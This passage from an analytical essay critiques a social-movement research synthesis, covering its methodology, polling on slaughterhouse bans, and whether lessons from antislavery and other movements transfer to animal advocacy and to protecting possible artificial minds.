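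Harris also left out some significant correlations that looked especially misleading because of known confounders or problems with the method. This was probably better than publishing results that Harris believed to be spurious, but it means that the choice of which correlations to publish depended on one person's judgment of what was plausible, and it is easier to find fault with an unwelcome result than a welcome one. Harris did keep the corporate finding, which suggests that the omissions were not made simply to protect the institute's views.

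### One person's scores

Harris scored both the tactics and the success of every movement, knowing how each had turned out. Someone who regards British antislavery as a triumph may remember its public education more readily than its failed efforts. A researcher could reduce this problem by having one group of people score tactics and another score success. Hiding the outcome of abolition from the scorers would be hard, but they could be kept from knowing which hypotheses were being tested. Disagreements within each group would show how much of a score was guesswork.

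Small changes to the scores can make correlations lose significance. Harris gave the anti-abortion movement 2 out of 5 for institutional change a year before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, and most people would now score it above 3. Raising it just to 3 moves the corporate correlation from −0.70 to about −0.63 and the education correlation from 0.70 to about 0.64, and neither is then significant.

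Asking more people helps to average out individual quirks, but it has limits. For *Social Change and Protests* (2023), Apollo Surveys asked 120 academic experts what makes movements succeed, and they ranked the strategic use of nonviolent disruption as the most important tactical factor. But these experts know how the famous movements ended, and many of them have presumably read the same books. Animal Ask's *Choosing Tactics*, a review for animal advocates, concluded that detailed evidence on the success rates of individual tactics does not exist, so researchers have to infer them from more general factors.

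### Nine movements, but not nine separate tests

The nine movements count as separate evidence for a pattern only if they developed separately, and several did not. Harris reports that European political institutions were among the first to drive the fairly successful recent efforts to suspend executions in the United States. British and American antislavery also overlapped. One of the synthesis's own lessons is that influential institutions that adopt a value can lead institutions in other countries to adopt it. If so, one movement's success may have partly caused another's, and the nine movements provide less evidence than nine unconnected ones would.

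The movements also come from different periods, which makes them harder to compare. St. Jules asked whether the corporate finding might just reflect a general rise in corporate campaigning, since antislavery and children's rights seem older than the anti-abortion and Fair Trade movements. St. Jules also suggested that corporations are more powerful now, so winning them over first may stop them from undermining a law later. Harris agreed, and had not compared trends over time because there was too little information.

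The scores give this worry some support. Without the two antislavery movements and children's rights, the correlation between success and corporate campaigns shrinks from −0.70 to about −0.48. Six movements are too few to distinguish that correlation from chance. It is still negative among these newer movements, so period may not explain all of it, but differences in what the movements were trying to change could explain the rest. Fair Trade, for example, aims to change what companies buy and sell, so it had to deal with companies, and global trade is hard to change by any method.

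The quality of the underlying studies varies too. Children's rights is one of Harris's main examples of a movement that succeeded with little corporate campaigning, and its scores draw on an intern-written study from the project that Animal Charity Evaluators had dropped. In an undated post titled "We are Discontinuing our Social Movement Project", the charity explained that the studies varied in quality and that it lacked the resources to improve them. Some of the interns had said that they did not have enough time, and no permanent member of staff could revise the studies afterwards. The archived project page, *Social Movement Analysis*, carries a notice that the work no longer represents the quality of the charity's current research.

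The charity still thought that studying other movements might be vital for animal advocacy, and it welcomed the institute's antislavery report. A weak study can also still contain accurate facts. But the synthesis gives the movements equal weight in its correlations, whether their scores came from a long report that outside scholars had checked or from an intern's summer project.

### Where comparison corrected a lesson

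Comparison was most useful to the institute when it involved only two movements and no statistics. An animal advocate who read only the anti-abortion study, with its lesson about the Catholic Church, might reasonably have sought support from bishops. The death penalty study, which found that religious leaders may offer little support, would have given that advocate a reason to hesitate. The two findings are compatible, because Harris wrote only about what "may" happen. Together they raise the narrower question of how much particular leaders would commit to the cause. An endorsement doesn't show this, but an advocate can try to find out before investing in the alliance.

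This worked because Harris took a specific claim from one movement and checked it against another. Harris quotes the social scientist Bernhard Ebbinghaus on the "small-N problem", which is that there are always more possible explanations than cases to test them on. The correlations are an extreme case, since they began with 43 metrics and nine movements. Ebbinghaus thought that well-chosen comparisons could still rule out some of the explanations. The religious alliance comparison is a good example, and the institute could have produced more like it by listing the main claims from each study and checking each claim against the next study.

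### One movement in many states

Another way to get more cases is to study a single movement in many places. In a 2004 study that Harris discusses, the sociologists Sarah Soule and Susan Olzak examined why some American states ratified the Equal Rights Amendment between 1972 and 1982 and others did not. The amendment would have guaranteed equal legal rights regardless of sex. Every state legislature was considering the same text in the same decade, under the same national government, so the historical period and the movement's goal could not explain the differences between states.

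They concluded that sympathetic politicians mattered in combination with organised campaigners, but may not have mattered much by themselves. Where Democrats held many seats and the American Association of University Women had many chapters, the rate of ratification was more than four times the rate where both were average. The same was true for opponents. Where the Republican Party and the groups opposed to the amendment were both unusually strong, the chance of ratification fell by 88%.

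Other researchers have used this design. In *How Movements Win*, McCammon, Campbell and colleagues studied the campaigns for women's suffrage, which won significant voting rights in 29 states before the Nineteenth Amendment extended the vote to women nationally. They found evidence that changes in relations between men and women had helped the campaigns succeed, alongside the movements' own resources and arguments. ICPSR's *A unique look at why the Equal Rights Amendment failed* describes a 2025 study by J. M. Strickland, who looked for signs that lobbying had changed votes. Strickland assembled 6,952 votes by individual state legislators and lobbying records from 374 legislative sessions, whereas Harris had nine rows of rough impressions.

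States copy and react to one another, so they are not independent either, and they differ in wealth, religion and much else. The larger problem is that findings about one movement may not apply to others. Harris was unsure how far the findings on the Equal Rights Amendment applied elsewhere. The political scientist Marco Giugni had compared the ecology, antinuclear and peace movements in the United States, Switzerland and Italy, and his results did not hold consistently across either movements or countries. Harris replied that Giugni had compared broad conditions such as public opinion and political alliances, and that findings about specific tactics might apply more widely. That is possible, but the synthesis had too few cases to show it.

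Giugni did draw one general conclusion, similar to Soule and Olzak's. Political allies and favourable public opinion help a movement change policy, but only when the movement itself stays mobilised. This matters for one of the synthesis's main recommendations, that animal advocates should sometimes go straight to decision-makers without first winning over the public. The advice may well be right for technical rules that few voters notice. For a contested law, both studies suggest that an advocate with a friendly legislator still needs an organised movement.

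## Do lessons from human movements carry over to animals and AI?

Suppose historians agreed that petitions made Parliament end the slave trade. An animal advocate who wanted to copy the petitioners would still have to assume that whatever made petitions work in Britain around 1790 is also present today. Perhaps they worked because mass petitioning was new, or because politicians feared unrest among people who couldn't vote. In either case, a modern petition could fail even if the historians were right.

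### From slavery to animal farming

Anthis and Anthis give long lists of similarities and differences between British slavery and modern animal farming. They sort most of the differences by whether they make ending animal farming harder or easier. This helps an advocate judge the odds of success, but an advocate choosing between tactics needs to know which piece of advice each difference affects. Some of their differences look like this when sorted that way:

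| Difference | Advice it affects | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Enslaved people rebelled, which made the colonies dangerous and costly to hold. Farmed animals can't organise. | Any lesson that credits campaigners with emancipation | Weaker, because campaigners had help that animal advocates won't get |
| Freed people such as Olaudah Equiano could tell their own stories. | Draw attention to a few freed victims | Weaker, though advocates now have video |
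| Free workers could produce the same sugar. Nobody can yet replace all animal products satisfactorily. | Seek laws before consumers change their habits | Weaker until substitutes improve |
| The slave trade supplied many of the colonies' slaves. Farms breed nearly all their animals. | Win one large partial ban first | Unclear, because a trade ban has no close equivalent |
| About 5% of British citizens could vote at the time of the first petition. Most adults can now. | Mobilise the public to put pressure on government | Stronger, if the public is sympathetic |

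The lack of an equivalent to the trade ban is a serious problem because one of the report's main pieces of advice is modeled on the ban. Anthis and Anthis concede that a trade ban is "likely not an appropriate analogy" for animal farming, and they look for a reform of similar size. Their candidates include a minimum amount of space per animal, size limits on farms, and a ban on slaughterhouses. A space requirement might only raise prices, while a ban on slaughterhouses would eliminate most meat, eggs and dairy. They defend the slaughterhouse ban by pointing out that people expected the trade ban to end most slavery gradually, since deaths among enslaved people in the West Indies exceeded births. But the trade ban did not leave British shoppers in 1807 facing the loss of sugar.

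The abolitionists started with the trade partly because they thought colonial self-government and property law would make slavery itself harder to ban. Anthis and Anthis acknowledge that these barriers are weaker or absent for animal farming, so the case for proceeding in stages may be weaker too.

Sentience Institute defends the comparison by arguing that enslaved people had little voice in practice. Most could not read, and the British public heard about their lives mainly from white observers. Abolition succeeded anyway, which suggests that a movement can succeed while relying heavily on allies. This is a reasonable point about testimony, but it doesn't address enslaved people's rebellions.

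### How much did excluded groups win for themselves?

In 2020 Mauricio Baker took the point about rebellion much further, after a summer researching how slavery ended and voting rights spread around the world. Baker argued that powerful groups usually extended protection when they had something to gain, often because the excluded group could cause trouble or offer help. Besides the rebellion in Haiti, Baker cited France, the United States and Cuba, where governments freed slaves partly to win their military support. Rulers in Central and Eastern Europe ended serfdom because they thought it weakened their armies, and elites mostly extended the vote under threat of revolution.

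Baker built a simple model from these cases, in which one group decides whether to include another. Exclusion is more likely if exploiting the other group is profitable, including it would be burdensome, or people hold hostile values. Inclusion is more likely if the excluded group can resist or would make a useful ally, if other societies apply pressure, or if people hold sympathetic values. Animals and future generations cannot resist and have nothing to offer as allies, but exploiting them can be as profitable as ever. Baker concluded that past progress is a poor guide to whether moral concern will extend to them.

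Harris objected that Baker had mixed two kinds of case. People demanding the vote campaigned for themselves, and scientists who regulated genetic engineering protected everyone alive, including themselves. Harris thought it close to circular to pick changes that helped future generations by accident and then report that concern for future generations had not driven them. The way to learn how ally-led movements fare is to study them, as Sentience Institute had tried to do.

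Baker mostly agreed, but replied that the target was the cruder argument that the moral circle will keep growing because it has kept growing so far. Baker had once accepted this argument and thought it common among effective altruists. Baker added that the shortage of ally-led movements for democracy was informative, because if sympathy were a strong force, one might expect more people with the vote to have campaigned for those without it. Baker allowed that the large movement for farmed animals might mean their situation is different. Harris came away slightly less confident that the moral circle would keep expanding.

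Harris was right about which cases are relevant, but it is hard to find movements driven by allies alone. Harris told Baker that the prisoners' rights movement had turned out to be less ally-led than expected. Antislavery is also a mixed case. Anthis and Anthis doubt that the unsuccessful revolts, as political acts, did much for emancipation. But they also report that in the year before emancipation, a minister, a vice admiral and others warned that Britain could lose its colonies unless it freed the slaves very soon. The Jamaican revolt, which had just taken place, presumably made that warning more persuasive.

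Voiceless groups can win some protections even if Baker's argument is right. In 1822, Parliament made it a crime to beat or mistreat cattle and sheep, without any threat from the animals. But the law required little sacrifice from most people, so it fits Baker's model. As Baker admitted, the model's good fit is unsurprising because Baker built it from the cases it explains. Still, it gives advocates a reason to be more confident about winning protections that require little sacrifice than about ending a profitable industry.

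Harris criticised Extinction Rebellion for borrowing from movements led by their beneficiaries, and that borrowing is an example of the missing premise. Sentience Institute raises the same difficulty on its page of foundational questions, where it lists the apparent success of confrontation in women's suffrage and civil rights as an argument for confrontation by animal advocates, then notes that allies lead animal advocacy and that the implications are unclear. Who leads a movement could plausibly matter because civil rights protesters were themselves the victims of the rules they broke, whereas the animals are not present when activists block a restaurant.

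### Prices and the farm lobby

Readers of the 2021 synthesis raised two further differences on the Effective Altruism Forum. St. Jules pointed out that welfare reforms often make animal products more expensive, which helps plant-based and cultured substitutes compete on price. A reform could therefore help end animal farming even if it did not improve public attitudes. St. Jules thought this might weaken the synthesis's warnings about incremental reform and its case for diversifying beyond corporate campaigns.

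Harris replied that there were many such differences and that this one was smaller than it looked. Restrictions on clinics make abortions more expensive, and restrictions on lethal injection slightly raise the cost of executions. St. Jules answered that opinions about abortion and the death penalty depend mainly on ethics or politics, whereas many people would switch to substitutes once they were cheap enough. Harris was inclined to agree that cost has little effect on support for abortion or executions. St. Jules has the stronger argument, because the past movements had no close equivalent to a cheap substitute that most consumers would accept, so we can't learn from them how much a price rise would help.

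Another commenter, saulius, questioned the advice to seek laws that lack public support, because farmers have a lot of political power in most countries and so seem more likely than animal advocates to push through unpopular policies. Harris accepted that this might generally be true at present. The advice might still work for technical matters, such as research funding for substitutes, or for larger changes if elite opinion shifted, as it seems to have done on the death penalty in Europe.

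History gives some support to both sides. Anthis and Anthis cite the view that the proslavery lobby was the strongest of its time, yet it lost. They also note that the farming industry spends little on lobbying compared with industries such as health or oil. But the abolitionists had the support of petitions and an election, so their victory is poor evidence that advocates could beat a strong lobby without public support.

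### Is the public already on side?

Anthis and Anthis used British petitions against the slave trade to suggest that the public may be readier for radical change than advocates assume. Probably about two-fifths of adults in Manchester signed one soon after the campaign began in 1787. Roughly 1% of British men signed over the next year, and 7% did four years later. Anthis and Anthis compared these figures with a survey in which 47% of US adults supported a ban on slaughterhouses. They warned that such polls may be unreliable, but thought current support might match or exceed the antislavery movement's support at the time of its first petition.

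Signing a petition takes more effort than agreeing with a statement in a survey, and many people who disliked the slave trade may never have had the chance to sign. The 7% who signed is therefore a minimum for the share of men who opposed the trade, while the 47% in the survey may be far more than the share who would act or vote against slaughterhouses.

The 47% comes from Anthis (2017), in *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017*, and excludes people with no opinion. The institute had predicted between 15% and 42%, so the result surprised its staff too. In the same survey, 97.5% agreed that eating animals is a personal choice and that nobody has the right to tell them what to do about it. That view is hard to reconcile with wanting to close every slaughterhouse.

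According to Illinois Extension (2018), researchers at Oklahoma State University thought the figure "frankly seemed outrageous", so they asked the question again and also got 47%. They then asked supporters whether they had known that slaughterhouses turn livestock into meat and that they could not eat meat without them. About 27% of them apparently had not. Counting these people as opponents reduced support to 34%, which the researchers still considered very high. They suspected that earlier questions about the treatment of animals had increased support.

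The largest drop came when Rethink Priorities changed the question for *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*. Researchers explained what a slaughterhouse is, gave an argument on each side, and asked some respondents to explain their answers.

| Survey | Respondents | Question | Support for a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthis, 2017 | 1,094 | Bare statement | 47% |
| Rethink Priorities, July 2022 | 350 | Definition and arguments | 20% |
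| Rethink Priorities, July 2022 | 350 | The same, with a request to explain | 8% |
| Rethink Priorities, August–September 2022 | 2,698 | The same, with a request to explain | 16% |

The July samples were small, and their margins of error overlap (11–35% and 4–14%), so it isn't clear how much the request to explain mattered. The last survey is more precise (13–19%), and 68% of its respondents opposed the ban. Part of the gap with 2017 arises because the 2017 figure excludes "don't know" answers, but including them would lower it only to 43%.

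Jacy Reese Anthis replied that no wording is objectively correct. In a 2021 question about banning all animal farming, the institute had also given people arguments on both sides, and the average answer was 4.12 on a scale from 1 to 6, slightly in favour. That version mentioned harm to humans as well as animals, and a transition to plant-based and cultured foods, whereas in Rethink Priorities' version supporters argued that killing animals is wrong. Anthis is right that neither version is neutral. But if support changes this much with the wording, most people probably don't have a firm opinion, and a well-funded opposing campaign could change their minds.

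Votes are a better test, because voters hear from both sides and the result has consequences. In 2022, Swiss voters rejected a ban on factory farming, with 37% in favour. A ban on new slaughterhouses in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, got 48% of the vote that year, but its backers said they had no objection to slaughterhouses outside the city. In 2024, Denver voters rejected closing the city's slaughterhouse by nearly two to one.

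Anthis and Anthis argue that advocates can begin a campaign before most people support it, as the abolitionists did when ending slavery still sounded fanciful. That lesson still holds, since it doesn't depend on the 47% figure. But the polls don't show that animal advocates are as close to winning as the abolitionists were in 1787, twenty years before they ended the slave trade.

### Testing a lesson about reform

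Researchers can test some historical lessons directly on modern audiences. One good candidate is the antislavery report's lesson that small reforms create more momentum than complacency. *The Effects of Exposure to Information About Animal Welfare Reforms* (*Anthrozoös*, 2022) describes a preregistered experiment that randomly assigned 1,520 US adults to read one of three short articles. The articles covered companies' promises to buy only cage-free eggs, the battery cages that egg producers use now, or traffic jams. Everyone then answered five questions about their opposition to animal farming, on a scale from 1 to 7.

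| Comparison | Difference in points | Standardised effect (d) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reforms vs traffic jams | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.258 |
| Battery cages vs traffic jams | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.021 |
| Reforms vs battery cages | −0.10 | −0.07 | 0.527 |

The researchers had predicted that reading about reforms would increase opposition more than reading either of the other articles, but it did not do so to a statistically significant degree. Reading about battery cages increased opposition only slightly compared with reading about traffic jams.

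The experiment gives even less support to the fear that reforms make people complacent. People who read about reforms were less likely than the traffic-jam group to believe that farmed animals are treated well. In an exploratory analysis, they were also more supportive of further welfare reforms (d = 0.15, p = 0.044). Small reforms may therefore build support for more small reforms without doing much for abolition, which would be a narrower lesson than the one from 1833.

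The experiment only partly tests the historical claim, because it did not meet the conditions Anthis and Anthis attached to that claim. The cage-free article was fairly neutral and did not call for abolition, and participants did not have years to watch companies break their promises. Much of the momentum in the British case also came from politicians losing patience with slaveholders, which a survey of ordinary readers can't reproduce. But an advocate who publicises reforms without meeting those conditions should expect results closer to the experiment's than to Britain's.

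### Artificial minds

Harris also drew advice for people who want to protect future sentient beings, including artificial ones. They should first build a credible, professional movement and seek broad public participation later. Harris gave three historical comparisons:

- The recent efforts to suspend US executions began with established institutions and professionals, including the American Bar Association and Supreme Court justices, and grassroots groups joined later. Early twentieth-century opponents of the death penalty had started with grassroots campaigns in the states.
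- Britain's Abolition Committee had elite leaders and then mobilised the public. The American Anti-Slavery Society had less professional leaders and started with mass messaging. It grew quickly but won little until advocates changed their approach.
- The US anti-abortion movement was more focused on the public than its opponents were at several points when it suffered major defeats.

The British example is weaker than it looks. Harris describes the Abolition Committee as led by members of Parliament, but nine of its twelve founders were Quakers, whose refusal to swear oaths kept them out of Parliament. The Manchester petition came within a year of the committee's founding, so the professional phase was very short. Anthis and Anthis report that Quakers had quietly lobbied politicians and judges before 1787, apparently without success. The American society faced slaveholders with seats in Congress,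 which may explain its failures better than its leaders' lack of credentials does.

The death penalty comparison is better because it concerns one issue in one country. But some states abolished the death penalty in the early twentieth century and then brought it back. Grassroots campaigning may have won laws that it couldn't keep, which would still favour Harris's advice. The periods also differ in many ways besides who spoke first.

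There is a better argument for the advice than these histories. In Anthis's 2017 survey, 87% of people with an opinion agreed that farmed animals feel pain about as much as humans do, so animal advocates can start from a fact that most people accept. Whether any artificial system can feel anything is disputed, and advocates for such systems have to address that question first. Experts on consciousness seem better placed to do this than a mass movement, which could lose credibility it would need later if it made confident claims too early. Harris also argues that many of the issues will be technical and that decision-makers may pay little attention to public opinion on them.

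Of the institute's cases, the anti-abortion movement comes closest to sharing this problem, because people disagree about what a fetus can feel and what moral status it has. That makes it more useful than antislavery for thinking about AI, at least on this point. Its history does not suggest that the argument over moral status will end soon.

Other similarities are only partial. Artificial minds would depend on allies at first, as animals do. Unlike animals, they can produce fluent statements about their own feelings, which advocates could cite as testimony. These statements are much weaker evidence than Equiano's autobiography, though, because a chatbot learns from human writing and its developer can train it to claim or deny feelings. Baker's argument might also apply differently. If artificial minds became powerful enough to resist or bargain, they would have influence that animals lack,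 and the history of ally-led movements would become less relevant.

A less prominent finding in the synthesis may transfer better. Harris notes that the antislavery and anti-death penalty movements won their first laws in places where people did not regularly use the practice. If no sentient artificial minds exist yet, few businesses depend on exploiting them, and protection might be easier to secure now than later. Harris also found that companies give in more easily over products that bring in little of their profit. This suggests that a company whose main product is an AI model would strongly resist restrictions once they affect its business. Acting early would avoid some of that resistance, but legislators would have to write the law without an agreed test for which systems it covers.
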